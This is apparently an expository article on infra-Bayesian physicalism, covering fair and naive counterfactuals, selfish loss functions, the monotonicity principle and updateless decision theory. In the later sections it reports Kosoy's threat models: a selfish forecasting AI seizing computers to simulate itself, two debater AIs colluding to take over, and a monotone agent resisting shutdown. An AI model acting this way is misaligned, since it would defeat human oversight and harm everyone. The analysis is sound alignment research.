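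Kosoy and Appel treat the supposition that G follows a policy π as extra information about mathematics. The agent starts with Knightian uncertainty about its own outputs, so its beliefs already include contributions in which G follows each possible policy. To suppose that G follows π, the agent keeps only the contributions that put all their mass on cases consistent with π. Kosoy told Filan that the same operation works for any program. For example, to suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give output 1 zero probability.

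The difficult part is deciding which cases are consistent with π. Kosoy and Appel considered two definitions, which differ on whether the agent is responsible for the actions of copies of itself that have false memories.

### The loss of a policy

Both definitions fit into the same formula. Let ζ be the prior, which gives hypothesis Θᵢ the weight ζ(i), and let L be the agent's loss function, which assigns a number to each pair (y, α). If C^π is the set of pairs consistent with π, the loss of the policy is

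L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_{C^π})(L).

The agent calculates this in four steps:

1. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, which gives a belief about triples (y, α, x).
2. It forgets the physical states and averages the results with the weights from the prior. In symbols, Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) pr Br(Θᵢ), where pr forgets x.
3. It intersects this set with ⊤_{C^π}, which contains every contribution that has all its mass on C^π. This is the step that supposes the program follows π.
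4. It takes the highest expected loss among the contributions that remain.

The agent then adopts the policy with the lowest L_pol.

The transform comes before the mixing because mixing can hide a screen's dependence on a program, as with the trusted calculator and the one that always displays the wrong digit. Kosoy and Appel proved that the mixture of the transformed hypotheses is always a subset of the transform of the mixture, so mixing first never adds information. Because the worst case over a larger set is at least as bad, an agent that mixed first could overestimate its losses. They also proved that the order makes no difference if the hypotheses have no physical states in common, because each state can then be traced to one hypothesis.

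As a result, the agent finds the worst case under each hypothesis and then takes an ordinary weighted average of these worst cases. It doesn't assume that the worst hypothesis is true.

As an example of the formula, suppose the small agent cares about one more program, p, which outputs 0 or 1, and is totally ignorant of the output. The agent loses 10 if the world doesn't run p and nothing if it does. There are now 64 computational universes, since each of the 32 policies can occur with either output of p.

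Under the "workshop" hypothesis, the light is always red, and a calculator can run p and display the result. The calculator switches on only if the agent takes action 0, sees red and then takes action 1.

If the program follows 01011, the calculator comes on and its screen depends on p. Every α that the bridge transform allows then fixes the output of p, so the loss is 0. If the program follows 00011, the calculator stays off. Something the agent can't see might still be running p, but in the worst case nothing is, so the loss is 10.

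### Copies with false memories

The simplest definition of consistency requires the program to agree with π everywhere. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual:

C^π_naive = {(y, α) ∈ elΓ : G^y(h) = π(h) for every history h}.

For the small agent, this leaves π as the only possibility for what G does, combined with any α that contains it.

The words "every history" cause trouble because they include histories that never happened. If someone runs the code on 0r when the program has never taken action 0, the new copy has a false memory. Under the naive counterfactual, the agent must take this copy into account when it decides what to do after 0r.

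Suppose the agent gives the workshop hypothesis a weight of 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to a "forger" hypothesis. The forger never runs the program from the beginning. They run it once, on 0r, and switch on the calculator only if the program answers 0. For policies that start with action 0, the naive losses are:

| Action after 0r | Loss in the workshop | Loss with the forger | Weighted loss |
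|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Starting with action 1 can't bring the loss below 4, because the calculator in the workshop then stays off. The agent therefore chooses to answer 0 after 0r. If it is really in the workshop, there is no forger, but the possibility of one may still lead it to take action 0, see the red light and then leave the calculator off.

With these weights, the agent's choice looks like a sensible bet. The deeper problem is that experience can't improve the odds. Even if the agent spent years testing whether it was in the workshop, a forger could have started the program with a record of the same tests and results, so the record wouldn't show that the tests had taken place. In the interview, Kosoy said that an agent in this position can't rely on its memories, and so can't update on them or learn anything with certainty.

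Kosoy and Appel conclude that the naive counterfactual rules out any guarantee about learning. They also call it unfair, because it makes the agent responsible for copies with fake memories.

### The fair counterfactual

Kosoy and Appel's alternative, the fair counterfactual, requires the program to agree with π only on certain histories. For a given pair (y, α), they write H_{yα} for the set of histories h that meet two conditions:

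- **Memory condition.** Take any earlier point in h at which the agent acted. If g is the history up to that point and a is the action on record, then G^{y′}(g) = a for every y′ in α.
- **Computer condition.** The history h is the beginning of some destiny d that is consistent with what programs output in y.

The fair counterfactual is then

C^π_fair = {(y, α) ∈ elΓ : G^y(h) = π(h) for every h in H_{yα}}.

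A history fails the memory condition if the world never computed one of the recorded actions, in which case different members of α give different actions. It also fails if the world computed a different action from the one recorded. The empty history contains no actions, so it always meets the condition, and π always applies to the agent's first move.

The forger never runs the program on the empty history. In the forger's world, α can therefore contain some universes in which the program starts with 0 and others in which it starts with 1. The history 0r fails the memory condition, and π doesn't apply there. What the program answers on 0r remains a matter of Knightian uncertainty, even after the agent has supposed that it follows π. In the worst case it answers 1 and the forger leaves the calculator off. The loss with the forger is now 10 under every policy:

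| Action after 0r | Loss in the workshop | Loss with the forger | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The forger adds 6 to the loss of every policy, so it no longer affects the comparison between policies. The agent answers 1 after 0r, as it would if it were sure its memories were true. Kosoy told Filan that the copy in such a case is something external that the agent doesn't control.

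The agent can't rule out that the forger's world also runs the program on the empty history, somewhere unobserved. If so, 0r might count as a real memory after all. This doesn't change the figures, because the agent takes the worst case over every α that the bridge transform allows, including the α in which only the forger runs the program.

The fair counterfactual makes forged memories irrelevant to the agent's choice, but it doesn't make them any less likely. If the 0.6 is accurate, a program that answers 1 after 0r has an expected loss of 6, while one that answers 0 has an expected loss of 4. The fair agent accepts the higher loss in exchange for being able to act on what it remembers.

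### Where the policy applies

The memory condition is easiest to see in the original small agent, without p, whose computational universes are just the 32 policies. The digits of a policy give, in order, its actions on the empty history and on 0r, 0g, 1r and 1g. Suppose the agent is evaluating π = 01011. For several worlds, the table shows the largest α, the histories on which π applies, and how many policies in α remain possible for G.

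| What the world runs | Policies in α | Where π applies | Policies left for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty history (answer 0), then 0r (answer 1) | 8 | Empty history, 0r, 0g | 4 |
| Only 0r (answer 1) | 16 | Empty history | 8 |
| Empty history (answer 0), then 1r (answer 1) | 8 | Empty history, 0r, 0g | 2 |
| Nothing | 32 | Empty history | 16 |

The naive counterfactual would leave one policy in every row, 01011 itself.

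In the top row, the agent takes action 0, sees red and then takes action 1. All eight policies in α begin with 01, so the first action is 0 in each of them. A record of having taken action 0 is therefore true, and π applies on 0r. It also applies on 0g, although the world never runs the program there, because the memory condition concerns only the actions before the latest observation. The histories 1r and 1g fail this condition because they record a first action of 1, so the fourth and fifth digits are free. This leaves 01000, 01001, 01010 and 01011.

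When the world runs the program only on 0r, α contains the sixteen policies whose second digit is 1. Half of them start with action 0 and half with action 1. No record of a first action can pass, so π applies only on the empty history.

The two counterfactuals differ even more in this world when the agent evaluates 00011, which answers 0 after 0r. None of the sixteen policies in α does that, so under the naive counterfactual no pair with this α is consistent with 00011. Under the fair counterfactual, all eight members of α that start with 0 are consistent with it. The agent can then suppose that it follows 00011 and also accept that a copy with a false memory answers 1.

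In the third row, the program chooses action 0, and then someone runs it with a record of having chosen 1. Kosoy mentioned this case in the interview. The fair counterfactual excludes memories of doing something the agent wouldn't do, even if the program did run on the earlier history.

### Logical continuity

The memory condition checks actions but not whether observations are true. Suppose the program takes action 0 and a green light comes on, but a faulty cable reports red. The world then runs the program on 0r. The world has already computed the program's first action, and that action matches the record, so π applies on 0r as if the light had been red.

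For a physicalist agent, observing red means only that the world runs its program on an input containing r. Whether a red light caused that input is a question about physics, on which hypotheses can differ. The agent can allow for faulty cables by including them in its hypotheses and choosing its policy accordingly. But it can't protect itself against a forged past in this way, because if its past were forged, it couldn't trust the record of any test it ran.

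Filan asked Kosoy whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the continuity that the definition requires. Kosoy said it would not, because the program's input is a sequence of actions and observations, and the sequence is continuous if it picks up after sleep where it left off. Kosoy said the requirement is closer to "logical continuity" than to physical continuity. If the world runs the program on a long history, it must also have run the program on each shorter history leading up to that one.

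The definition doesn't require the same machine to do all this. One computer could run the program on the empty history and get action 0, and another computer far away could later run it on 0r. The set α records what the world determines about the program, but not where or when this happens, so the definition counts the second computer's copy as having a real memory. The order of the runs doesn't matter either.

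If a predictor runs the program from the empty history onwards and passes on each action correctly, every step meets the memory condition, so the agent's policy governs the simulated copy too. This matters in Newcomb-like problems.

It also follows that the forger in the earlier example could make the memory real by also running the program on the empty history. If the program answered 0, then 0r would pass the memory condition, and the agent would again have to take the forger into account. The fair counterfactual protects the agent against records of actions it never computed, but not always against someone who runs its code.

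### Reports from the agent's computer

An agent can learn mathematics from a computer only if it can trust the computer's results, and a computer with a bug might report wrong results. The computer condition deals with this problem.

The condition relies on a relation C between destinies and computational universes. Kosoy and Appel write dCy if destiny d is consistent with universe y before the agent knows anything about the physical world. Suppose that action a is a command to run program r, and that observation o reports that r returned i. If d contains a followed by o, and dCy holds, then r must output i in y. Kosoy and Appel leave the other details open because those details depend on how the agent operates the computer. The relation doesn't depend on whether the agent's policy would choose the actions in d.

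The small agent has no computer, so for it C holds between every destiny and every universe, and the computer condition has no effect. To give it a computer, let action 1 be the command to run p. Red reports that p output 1, and green reports that p output 0. C then works as follows:

| Destinies | Universes they are consistent with |
|---|---|
| 0r0, 0r1, 0g0, 0g1 | All |
| 1r0, 1r1 | Those in which p outputs 1 |
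| 1g0, 1g1 | Those in which p outputs 0 |

Now suppose the computer is faulty and always shows red. The program starts with action 1, so the world runs it on 1r. This history passes the memory condition, because the program did choose action 1. But if p outputs 0 in universe y, no destiny that begins with 1r is consistent with y. The history then fails the computer condition, so π doesn't apply to it.

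If p outputs 1, the report is true and π applies. The condition compares the report only with y, so a report can pass by accident. For example, the report of a computer that always shows red passes whenever p outputs 1.

The agent's choice after 1r therefore makes a difference only in universes where p outputs 1, so the agent can act as though the red light proved that p outputs 1. Hypotheses in which the computer lies remain in the agent's beliefs and can still raise its expected loss, but they can't affect how it responds to a lie. The condition treats false reports the same way the memory condition treats forged actions.

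### A tentative definition

Kosoy and Appel called the fair counterfactual tentative when they published it, because only one result supported it. They showed that C^π_fair depends only on what π does on histories that are possible under π. If a history includes an action that π would not have taken, what π does there doesn't affect C^π_fair.

To see why, take a pair (y, α) in C^π_fair and a history h that includes an action π wouldn't take. Let a be the first such action, and let g be the history just before it. If h met both conditions, g would meet them too, because the requirements for h include all the requirements for g. The program's action on g would then have to be π(g), since π applies on g. It would also have to be a, by the memory condition. These are different actions, so h can't meet both conditions, and π never applies on h.

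For the small agent, this means 01011 and 01000, which differ only on 1r and 1g, have the same fair counterfactual. The 32 policies fall into eight groups of four, one for each combination of a first action, a response to red and a response to green. The naive counterfactual treats all 32 as different, so it can give 01011 and 01000 different losses if someone runs the program on 1r, even though the program would never reach that history by its own actions.

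The result shows that the fair counterfactual doesn't depend on something that shouldn't affect it, but not that an agent using the definition will learn, which was the reason for introducing the definition. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the article had not proved any bounds on the agent's loss.

The later post *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the naive counterfactual because it is simpler. Switching to the fair counterfactual would change some of the expected losses, but the post's theorems would all still hold, so they give no reason to prefer either definition.

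*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes which loss functions the original theory allows an agent to have, but it still lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions required for learning and for formal guarantees.

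## Losses defined on the agent's own histories

The formula for the loss of a policy takes the agent's goals as given, in the form of L, the loss function on pairs (y, α). In the workshop example, L depended only on whether the world ran one program, p. A selfish agent cares about its own life, so it needs an L that refers to its own source code.

### What a loss can depend on

A Cartesian agent's loss depends on its actions and observations. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that this leaves out things people care about but don't observe, such as the suffering of someone they never see. A loss over physical states could include that person, but hypotheses don't all describe physical states in the same terms.

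One possible repair is to give every hypothesis a translation from its own physics into a fixed vocabulary that includes, for example, paperclips. Kosoy and Appel reject this because the translation would be another bridge rule. Once a hypothesis has a term for paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red. A superintelligence in another universe could also imprint a picture of our paperclips on the microscopic details of its own world, so that a very short translation would map those details to paperclips.

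The pairs (y, α) require no such translation. The agent needs α because y gives every program an output whether or not anything runs it. For example, y determines how Alice would react to winning a prize, but not whether she ever wins one. If the world runs a program, α also fixes its output, so y adds only the outputs that α does not fix.

An agent that wants paperclips must pick a model of physics in which paperclips are defined, and then want the world to run the computations that make up a paperclip-rich universe in that model. Kosoy and Appel work out a version of this for an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. They leave open how to do this when the model of physics involves chance.

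For such an agent, a simulated paperclip is as good as any other. Filan asked about a quantum world that simulates a classical universe and a classical world that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy agreed that the loss can't really distinguish them. Someone who wants only real chairs, not simulated ones, can't express that preference in the theory, though Kosoy suggested that giving up the distinction might also be liberating.

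### When the loss must mention the agent's code

Kosoy and Appel contrast the goal of maximizing my own happiness with that of maximizing Alice's. Alice's happiness depends on which inputs her program receives from the world. The definition of this second goal refers to her program but not to the agent pursuing it, so any agent can adopt it unchanged.

The goal "my own happiness" refers to a different program for each agent that adopts it. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the loss function take the agent's source code as an input, alongside y and α. If two agents with codes F and G both have this goal, one cares about runs of F and the other about runs of G, and they may compete for the same computer. If both have the goal "Alice's happiness", they want the same thing, and for Alice herself this goal is the same as "my own happiness".

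This matters when one agent is meant to adopt another's goals. All physicalist losses are functions of (y, α), whatever actions and observations the agent has, and Kosoy and Appel consider this an advantage when giving an AI a user's goals. But an AI that copied a selfish user's loss without first filling in the user's code would care about itself instead of the user.

In the interview, Kosoy described a selfish goal as wanting the universe to run one's source code on an input that amounts to taking a nice bath and eating tasty food. A sociable agent could want the same for other people's programs, or for a program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it.

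### The best experienced history

A selfish agent usually starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), which assigns a number to each destiny d. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.1 turns L into a loss on pairs (y, α).

The definition first picks out the experienced histories. H_{yα} is the set of histories that pass the memory and computer conditions of the fair counterfactual. An experienced history is one of these followed by an action, where the world settles that the program takes that action:

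X_{yα} = {ha : h ∈ H_{yα}, and G^{y′}(h) = a for every y′ in α}.

The physicalized loss is then

L_phys(y, α) = min over ha in X_{yα} of max over destinies d that begin with ha of L(d).

In words, the agent completes each experienced history in the worst possible way and takes the best result.

Suppose the small agent has these losses for the destinies that begin with action 0:

| Destiny | Loss |
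|---|---|
| 0r1 | 0.2 |
| 0r0 | 0.4 |
| 0g0 | 0.7 |
| 0g1 | 0.9 |

If the agent takes action 0, sees red and takes action 1, the world runs the agent's program on the empty history and on 0r. The experienced histories are 0 and 0r1. The worst destiny that begins with 0 has a loss of 0.9, while 0r1 is complete and has a loss of 0.2, so the physicalized loss is the lower value, 0.2. Extending a history never raises its worst-case loss, because it can only rule out possible completions. When the world runs a single complete life, the physicalized loss is therefore the Cartesian loss of that life.

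The same calculation covers early death and extra copies:

| What happens | Experienced histories | Physicalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| One full life, 0r1 | 0, 0r1 | 0.2 |
| One full life, 0g0 | 0, 0g0 | 0.7 |
| Death after action 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two copies, living 0r1 and 0g0 | 0, 0r1, 0g0 | 0.2 |

Death here means that nothing in the world depends on what the program would do next. The loss is then 0.9, even if the agent's policy is to take action 0 after green, which would have limited the loss to 0.7, because the definition covers every completion and not just those the policy allows. If losses added up over a longer life, the good years before death would still count, but the agent would have to treat every missing year as the worst possible.

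If the world never runs the program, there are no experienced histories, so the formula's minimum is undefined. The natural convention in that case is to use the worst loss of any destiny.

In the two-copy case, the minimum does not reflect the loss of the copy that sees green. That copy has a loss of 0.7, but the total would stay at 0.2 even if it took action 1 and had a loss of 0.9. When the agent decides what to do after green, it therefore has no reason to avoid the higher loss for that copy, as long as another copy is certain to live through 0r1.

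### Outputs that the world leaves open

A loss can also depend on situations that no copy of the agent encounters, because y determines what the agent would have done in them.

Suppose the light is always red and the agent's history is 0r1. The world never runs the program on 0g, but y still contains an answer for it. An agent could have a loss that adds 1 if its program would take action 1 after green, perhaps because it doesn't want to be an agent that would do that. When the agent evaluates policy 01011, the fair counterfactual fixes the answer on 0g at 0, so the extra loss is 0.

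If the loss instead adds 1 when the program would take action 1 on 1r, the choice of second action can't reduce the loss. The policy doesn't apply on 1r, so the agent assumes the worst case, in which the loss adds 1.

A selfish loss does not depend on these open outputs. For the small agent, which has no computer, L_phys depends only on α and the agent's code. L_phys can still depend on more than one life, because α also records what simulated copies of the agent do.

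### Agreement with the Cartesian loss

Kosoy and Appel checked their definition against a case where the right answer is known. If an agent is separate from its environment, a physicalist calculation should give the same loss as a Cartesian one. Their Corollary 4.3 proves that it does if the environment is causal, meaning that it responds only to the actions the agent takes and not to what the agent's policy would do in other situations.

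They describe the environment by a law W, which gives a set of probability distributions over destinies for each policy. To turn W into a physicalist hypothesis, they let the physical state be the destiny that occurs and assume total ignorance about which policy the program implements. In symbols, Θ_W = ⊤_Γ ⋉ W. The corollary is then

(pr Br(Θ_W) ∩ ⊤_{C^π_fair})(L_phys) = W(π; L),

where pr forgets the physical state and W(π; L) is the highest expected Cartesian loss of policy π under the law.

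The first step of the proof is to find which computations the world runs. When destiny d occurs, the largest α that passes the swap test is the set of all policies that would take the actions in d. For 0r1, these are the eight policies that begin with 01. Smaller sets are also possible, but they can't raise the loss, so we can ignore them in the calculation.

The experienced histories are then exactly the beginnings of d that end in an action. A history that departs from d at an observation leads to a situation where members of α disagree about what to do. If a history departs from d at an action, no member of α takes that action. L_phys therefore equals L(d).

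The remaining assumption is that the program follows π, which rules out every destiny whose actions differ from those of π. The program might still differ from π on histories that don't occur, but in a causal environment this can't change the probability of d. The expected loss is therefore the same as if the program followed π on every history.

For example, suppose the light after action 0 is red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4. Under policy 01011, the agent lives through either 0r1 or 0g0, and its expected loss on either calculation is the average over these two possible lives, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. If both lives occur in the same world, the physicalized loss is 0.2, the lower of their two losses.

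The corollary also requires the agent's computer to report only true results. Together with causality, this means the agent can't use the computer to simulate itself on any history other than its own past. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar result for an agent with a general-purpose computer, assuming the other programs are not entangled with the agent's own. Without that assumption, an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience them.

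### When a predictor simulates the agent

A predictor breaks the agreement because its behaviour depends on what the program does in a situation the agent may never face. The physical world then settles the program's output on two branches, so the experienced histories include one that a Cartesian agent would regard as hypothetical.

Suppose the agent's actual life has a Cartesian loss of 0.8. To decide how to treat the agent, a predictor has simulated the agent's program from the empty history to the end of a different life, which has a loss of 0.2. Both lives pass the memory condition, so the physicalized loss is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

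Being simulated can change which policy a selfish physicalist agent chooses. Suppose another policy would reduce the actual loss from 0.8 to 0.5 but increase the simulated loss from 0.2 to 0.3. A Cartesian agent that cares only about its actual life would switch to that policy, but the selfish physicalist agent would not, because its loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

Kosoy and Appel describe the mismatch as an artifact that non-selfish agents should be able to avoid, and leave the details to future work. One suggestion is a loss that counts only copies in the baseline reality. Another relies on the predictor stopping its simulations early. If the simulation stops before the last action and its worst completion has a loss of 1.0, the agent compares 0.8 with 1.0, and the result is 0.8 again.

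Stopping the simulation early works only if at least one way of finishing the simulated life has a high enough loss. If every way of finishing it had a loss of at most 0.5, the physicalized loss would also be at most 0.5, and the simulation would still count. The predictor may also be unable to stop in time, because the action it needs to predict might be the last one.

A selfish agent that controlled a powerful enough computer could also deliberately run its own code from the empty history on any observations it chose, and the results would count as experienced histories. Kosoy has argued that this makes some proposals for safe AI much less safe. For example, an AI that wants to make accurate forecasts has an incentive to take over the world and then run itself on inputs in which all its forecasts come true.

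Making the agent short-sighted doesn't remove the incentive. For a selfish physicalist agent, caring mainly about the near future means caring mainly about runs of its code on short histories. Those runs are just as valuable if they happen centuries later, so the agent can still benefit from a long-term plan to seize the computers it needs.

### The monotonicity principle

The original theory requires that, for fixed outputs y, the loss never increases when the world runs more computations. So destroying everything is always the worst outcome, and adding another copy or another world never makes the outcome worse.

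This requirement, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, comes from the bridge transform. As the stuck calculator showed, the transform never rules out that a program is running somewhere unseen. Kosoy and Appel proved that the expected loss under such a belief stays the same if we replace any loss function f with

f_max(y, α) = max of f(y, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

Suppose p simulates a person in pain, and f is 10 if the world runs p and 0 if it doesn't. Any α that leaves p unrealized has a smaller subset in which p is realized, so f_max is 10 whether or not α realizes p. The agent can prefer that p not run, but this doesn't affect its decisions, because in the worst case p is already running.

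Definition 3.1 satisfies the principle because it takes a minimum, which can't rise when there is one more experienced history. Kosoy and Appel call the definition somewhat arbitrary, and other formulas would work, such as a sum in which every extra history lowers the loss. But any selfish loss that obeys the principle must treat death as the worst outcome. They note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

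The monotonicity principle also rules out zero-sum games in which the losses depend on which computations run. If one agent's loss is L and its opponent's is −L, both can be monotone only if neither depends on which computations run. Kosoy applies this to debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Two selfish physicalist debaters could instead cooperate to take over the world, then run each debater's code with input telling it that it has won.

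*Infra-Bayesianism Naturally Leads to the Monotonicity Principle* illustrates the moral objection with an example. An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of this torture and no copies of the ice cream. If further copies of the same experience matter little or not at all, the torture adds almost no loss and the agent accepts.

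The post argues that this follows from infra-Bayesianism in general, given the assumption about copies. Kosoy replied in a comment that the result also requires Knightian uncertainty broad enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory allows this so that finer descriptions of the world don't contradict coarser ones. Kosoy conjectures that this matters for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

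Kosoy and Appel had already called the principle odd, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, that an agent need not rank death as the worst outcome because it can never be certain that death is final, and that we might have to accept the consequences.

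Kosoy and Appel suggested that an AI with a monotone version of its user's loss might still do fairly well. It could go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then something else has probably gone badly wrong. It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, since one good world would keep the loss low however bad the others were. They saw little incentive for the AI to do this in most cases, but an AI serving several users might build a separate world for each, and one user's world might contain what another considers atrocities.

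### Removing the restriction

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which Marcus Ogren wrote with mathematics from Kosoy, removes the monotonicity principle by replacing the bridge transform with a conservative version. The conservative bridge transform assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must.

The construction starts from the original transform and keeps only the maximal contributions, meaning those with no mass that could move to a larger α. It then adds everything the swap operation produces from these. Finally, it adds mixtures, limits and smaller contributions, so that the result is a set of the usual kind.

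With the trusted calculator, p is still realized. With the stuck calculator, the conservative transform keeps only the largest α, which leaves both outputs possible, so p is unrealized. Suppose p simulates a person in pain and running it adds 10 to the agent's loss. The original theory gives a loss of 10 with either calculator. Now the loss is 10 with the trusted calculator and 0 with the stuck one, so the agent can act on its preference.

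This answers the broader claim that infra-Bayesianism itself leads to monotonicity. In the revised theory, the agent still plans for the worst case over sets of contributions and still doesn't count identical copies. The theory drops the assumption that anything might be running, as Kosoy's reply had suggested.

A selfish agent with several different lives can now value them in more ways. If its copies live through 0r1 and 0g0, with losses of 0.2 and 0.7, the original definition gives 0.2, the loss of the better-off copy. The agent could instead use the loss of the worse-off copy, 0.7, or the average, 0.45. Neither alternative is monotone, since adding the 0g0 life to a world that contains only 0r1 would raise the loss from 0.2. The agent could also count an early death as better than a full life with a loss of 0.9. The post doesn't recommend a particular replacement for Definition 3.1.

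The drawback is that more information can now raise the worst-case loss. The post gives an example with one physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2, which we can read as the two outputs of a program that nothing in the physical world depends on. Under the conservative transform, an agent that is totally ignorant of the output is certain that the program isn't running. If it narrows its hypothesis to universe 1, the agent becomes certain that the program is running. For an agent that loses 10 when the program runs and 0 otherwise, ruling out universe 2 therefore raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 10. Under the original transform, narrowing a hypothesis never raises the worst-case loss.

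A finer description of the world can have the same effect, for example when the agent discovers a working chip behind the stuck screen. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to harm learning somehow. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, and that this limits what anyone can guarantee about the agent's performance.

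If running the wrong program could create suffering, a non-monotone agent may also avoid computations it could learn from. The post suggests that it might be necessary to exempt a single trusted computer, so that the agent wouldn't worry about suffering simulated on it.

### Following a user's program instead

Kosoy has also proposed a "transcartesian" agent, which treats itself as an ordinary part of the world but gives its user a special place. The motivation is that humans may be Cartesian agents, since they find monotonicity counterintuitive and took a long time to accept that they have no privileged position in the universe. If they are, an AI that modelled its user as a physicalist might misunderstand what the user wants.

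Let G₀ be the user's program. Each hypothesis now includes a function τ, which reads the user's actions and observations off the physical state x. The hypothesis must also respect the user's program, so it may put mass on a pair (y, x) only if

G₀^y(h) = a whenever τ(x) begins with ha.

The actions that τ extracts from the physical world must be the ones that the user's program computes. The loss is a function of the history τ(x) and doesn't have to be monotone, so it can be lower for a short life than for a long, miserable one. Kosoy also allows a hybrid loss that depends on both τ(x) and (y, α) and is monotone only in (y, α).

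Simulations no longer distort the loss the way they did with the predictor. Suppose the user's life has a loss of 0.8 and a predictor simulates the user living through something with a loss of 0.2. If τ picks out the user's actual life, the loss is 0.8, however many other lives the user's program goes through elsewhere.

The function τ is a bridge rule for the user, so hypotheses are again penalized for the length of the translation. The AI could believe that the user lives in a simulation, even where a physicalist agent would find this unlikely. Kosoy argues that this isn't an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. This argument assumes that the user reasons like a Cartesian agent. A user who would dismiss the idea that physics changes when a towel covers a camera might not want an AI that takes seriously the equivalent idea about the user's own eyes.

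## How this compares with updateless decision theory

A physicalist agent picks a complete policy from its prior and keeps to it whatever it later observes. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the online forum LessWrong in 2009, does the same. UDT uses the naive counterfactual to suppose that a program follows a policy. Kosoy and Appel started from this approach but replaced the naive counterfactual with the fair one, so the two theories agree about many predictors and disagree about a few.

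### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and both together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so it takes both. The predictor expected this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, while an agent that takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

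Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that updates on what it sees gives heads a probability of zero, so paying just costs it $100. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential decision theory both lead the agent to refuse then, although either kind of agent would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. (Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the action is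 evidence for.) Such an agent has an incentive to rewrite itself before the toss into one that will pay.

### From single actions to whole policies

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, S, X and Y correspond to the agent's program G, its history h and its action.

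Dai treats the world as a collection of programs, some of which may run the AI's program, S, as a subroutine. The AI's preferences are about how those programs run. For each possible output Y, the AI estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It doesn't first use X to rule out worlds. In counterfactual mugging, S returns the same answer to "tails" whether the agent is being asked to pay or Omega is predicting the agent's response after heads. The AI counts the consequences in both cases, so it pays.

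Dai found a flaw in this procedure and corrected it in 2010. Suppose someone makes two copies of an agent and numbers them 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and they win $10 each if they choose different letters. Under the 2009 procedure, copy 1 considers only what S should return on the input "1". But the better answer depends on what S returns on "2", and the problem gives no reason to prefer either letter.

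Under the 2010 procedure, each copy compares rules that assign a letter to both copies. The rule "A for copy 1 and B for copy 2" wins, as does its reverse, while the two rules that give both copies the same letter lose. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie between the winning rules in the same way, and each carries out its part of the same rule.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the corrected procedure as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm calculates

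EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

Here E ranges over the ways the world might go, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E supposing the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest total without needing X, and returns f*(X) when it receives X.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI later presented functional decision theory, which is closely related to UDT. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers which output would have the best results. A good predictor evaluates the same function, so the agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Dai regards functional decision theory as MIRI's variant of UDT.

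### What the agent cares about

The physicalist calculation has the same parts as McAllister's formula. The policy π corresponds to f, and the loss L(y, α) corresponds to the utility U(E), except that the agent minimizes loss instead of maximizing utility. The prior, the bridge transform and the counterfactual together correspond to M. The main difference in form is that the physicalist agent takes a worst case within each hypothesis, while McAllister's algorithm uses a single probability distribution.

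Much of this resemblance comes from infra-Bayesianism and predates physicalism. Kosoy and Appel wrote in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that their approach "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT". Kosoy told Filan that an agent doesn't need physicalism to deal with predictors, and that adding it is similar to getting a better prior.

According to Kosoy, physicalism becomes important when agents bargain across universes. Suppose an agent likes apples but lives where bananas grow well, and an agent in another universe likes bananas but lives where apples grow well. They can't communicate, but if each can work out how the other reasons, each might grow the fruit the other likes, and both would gain.

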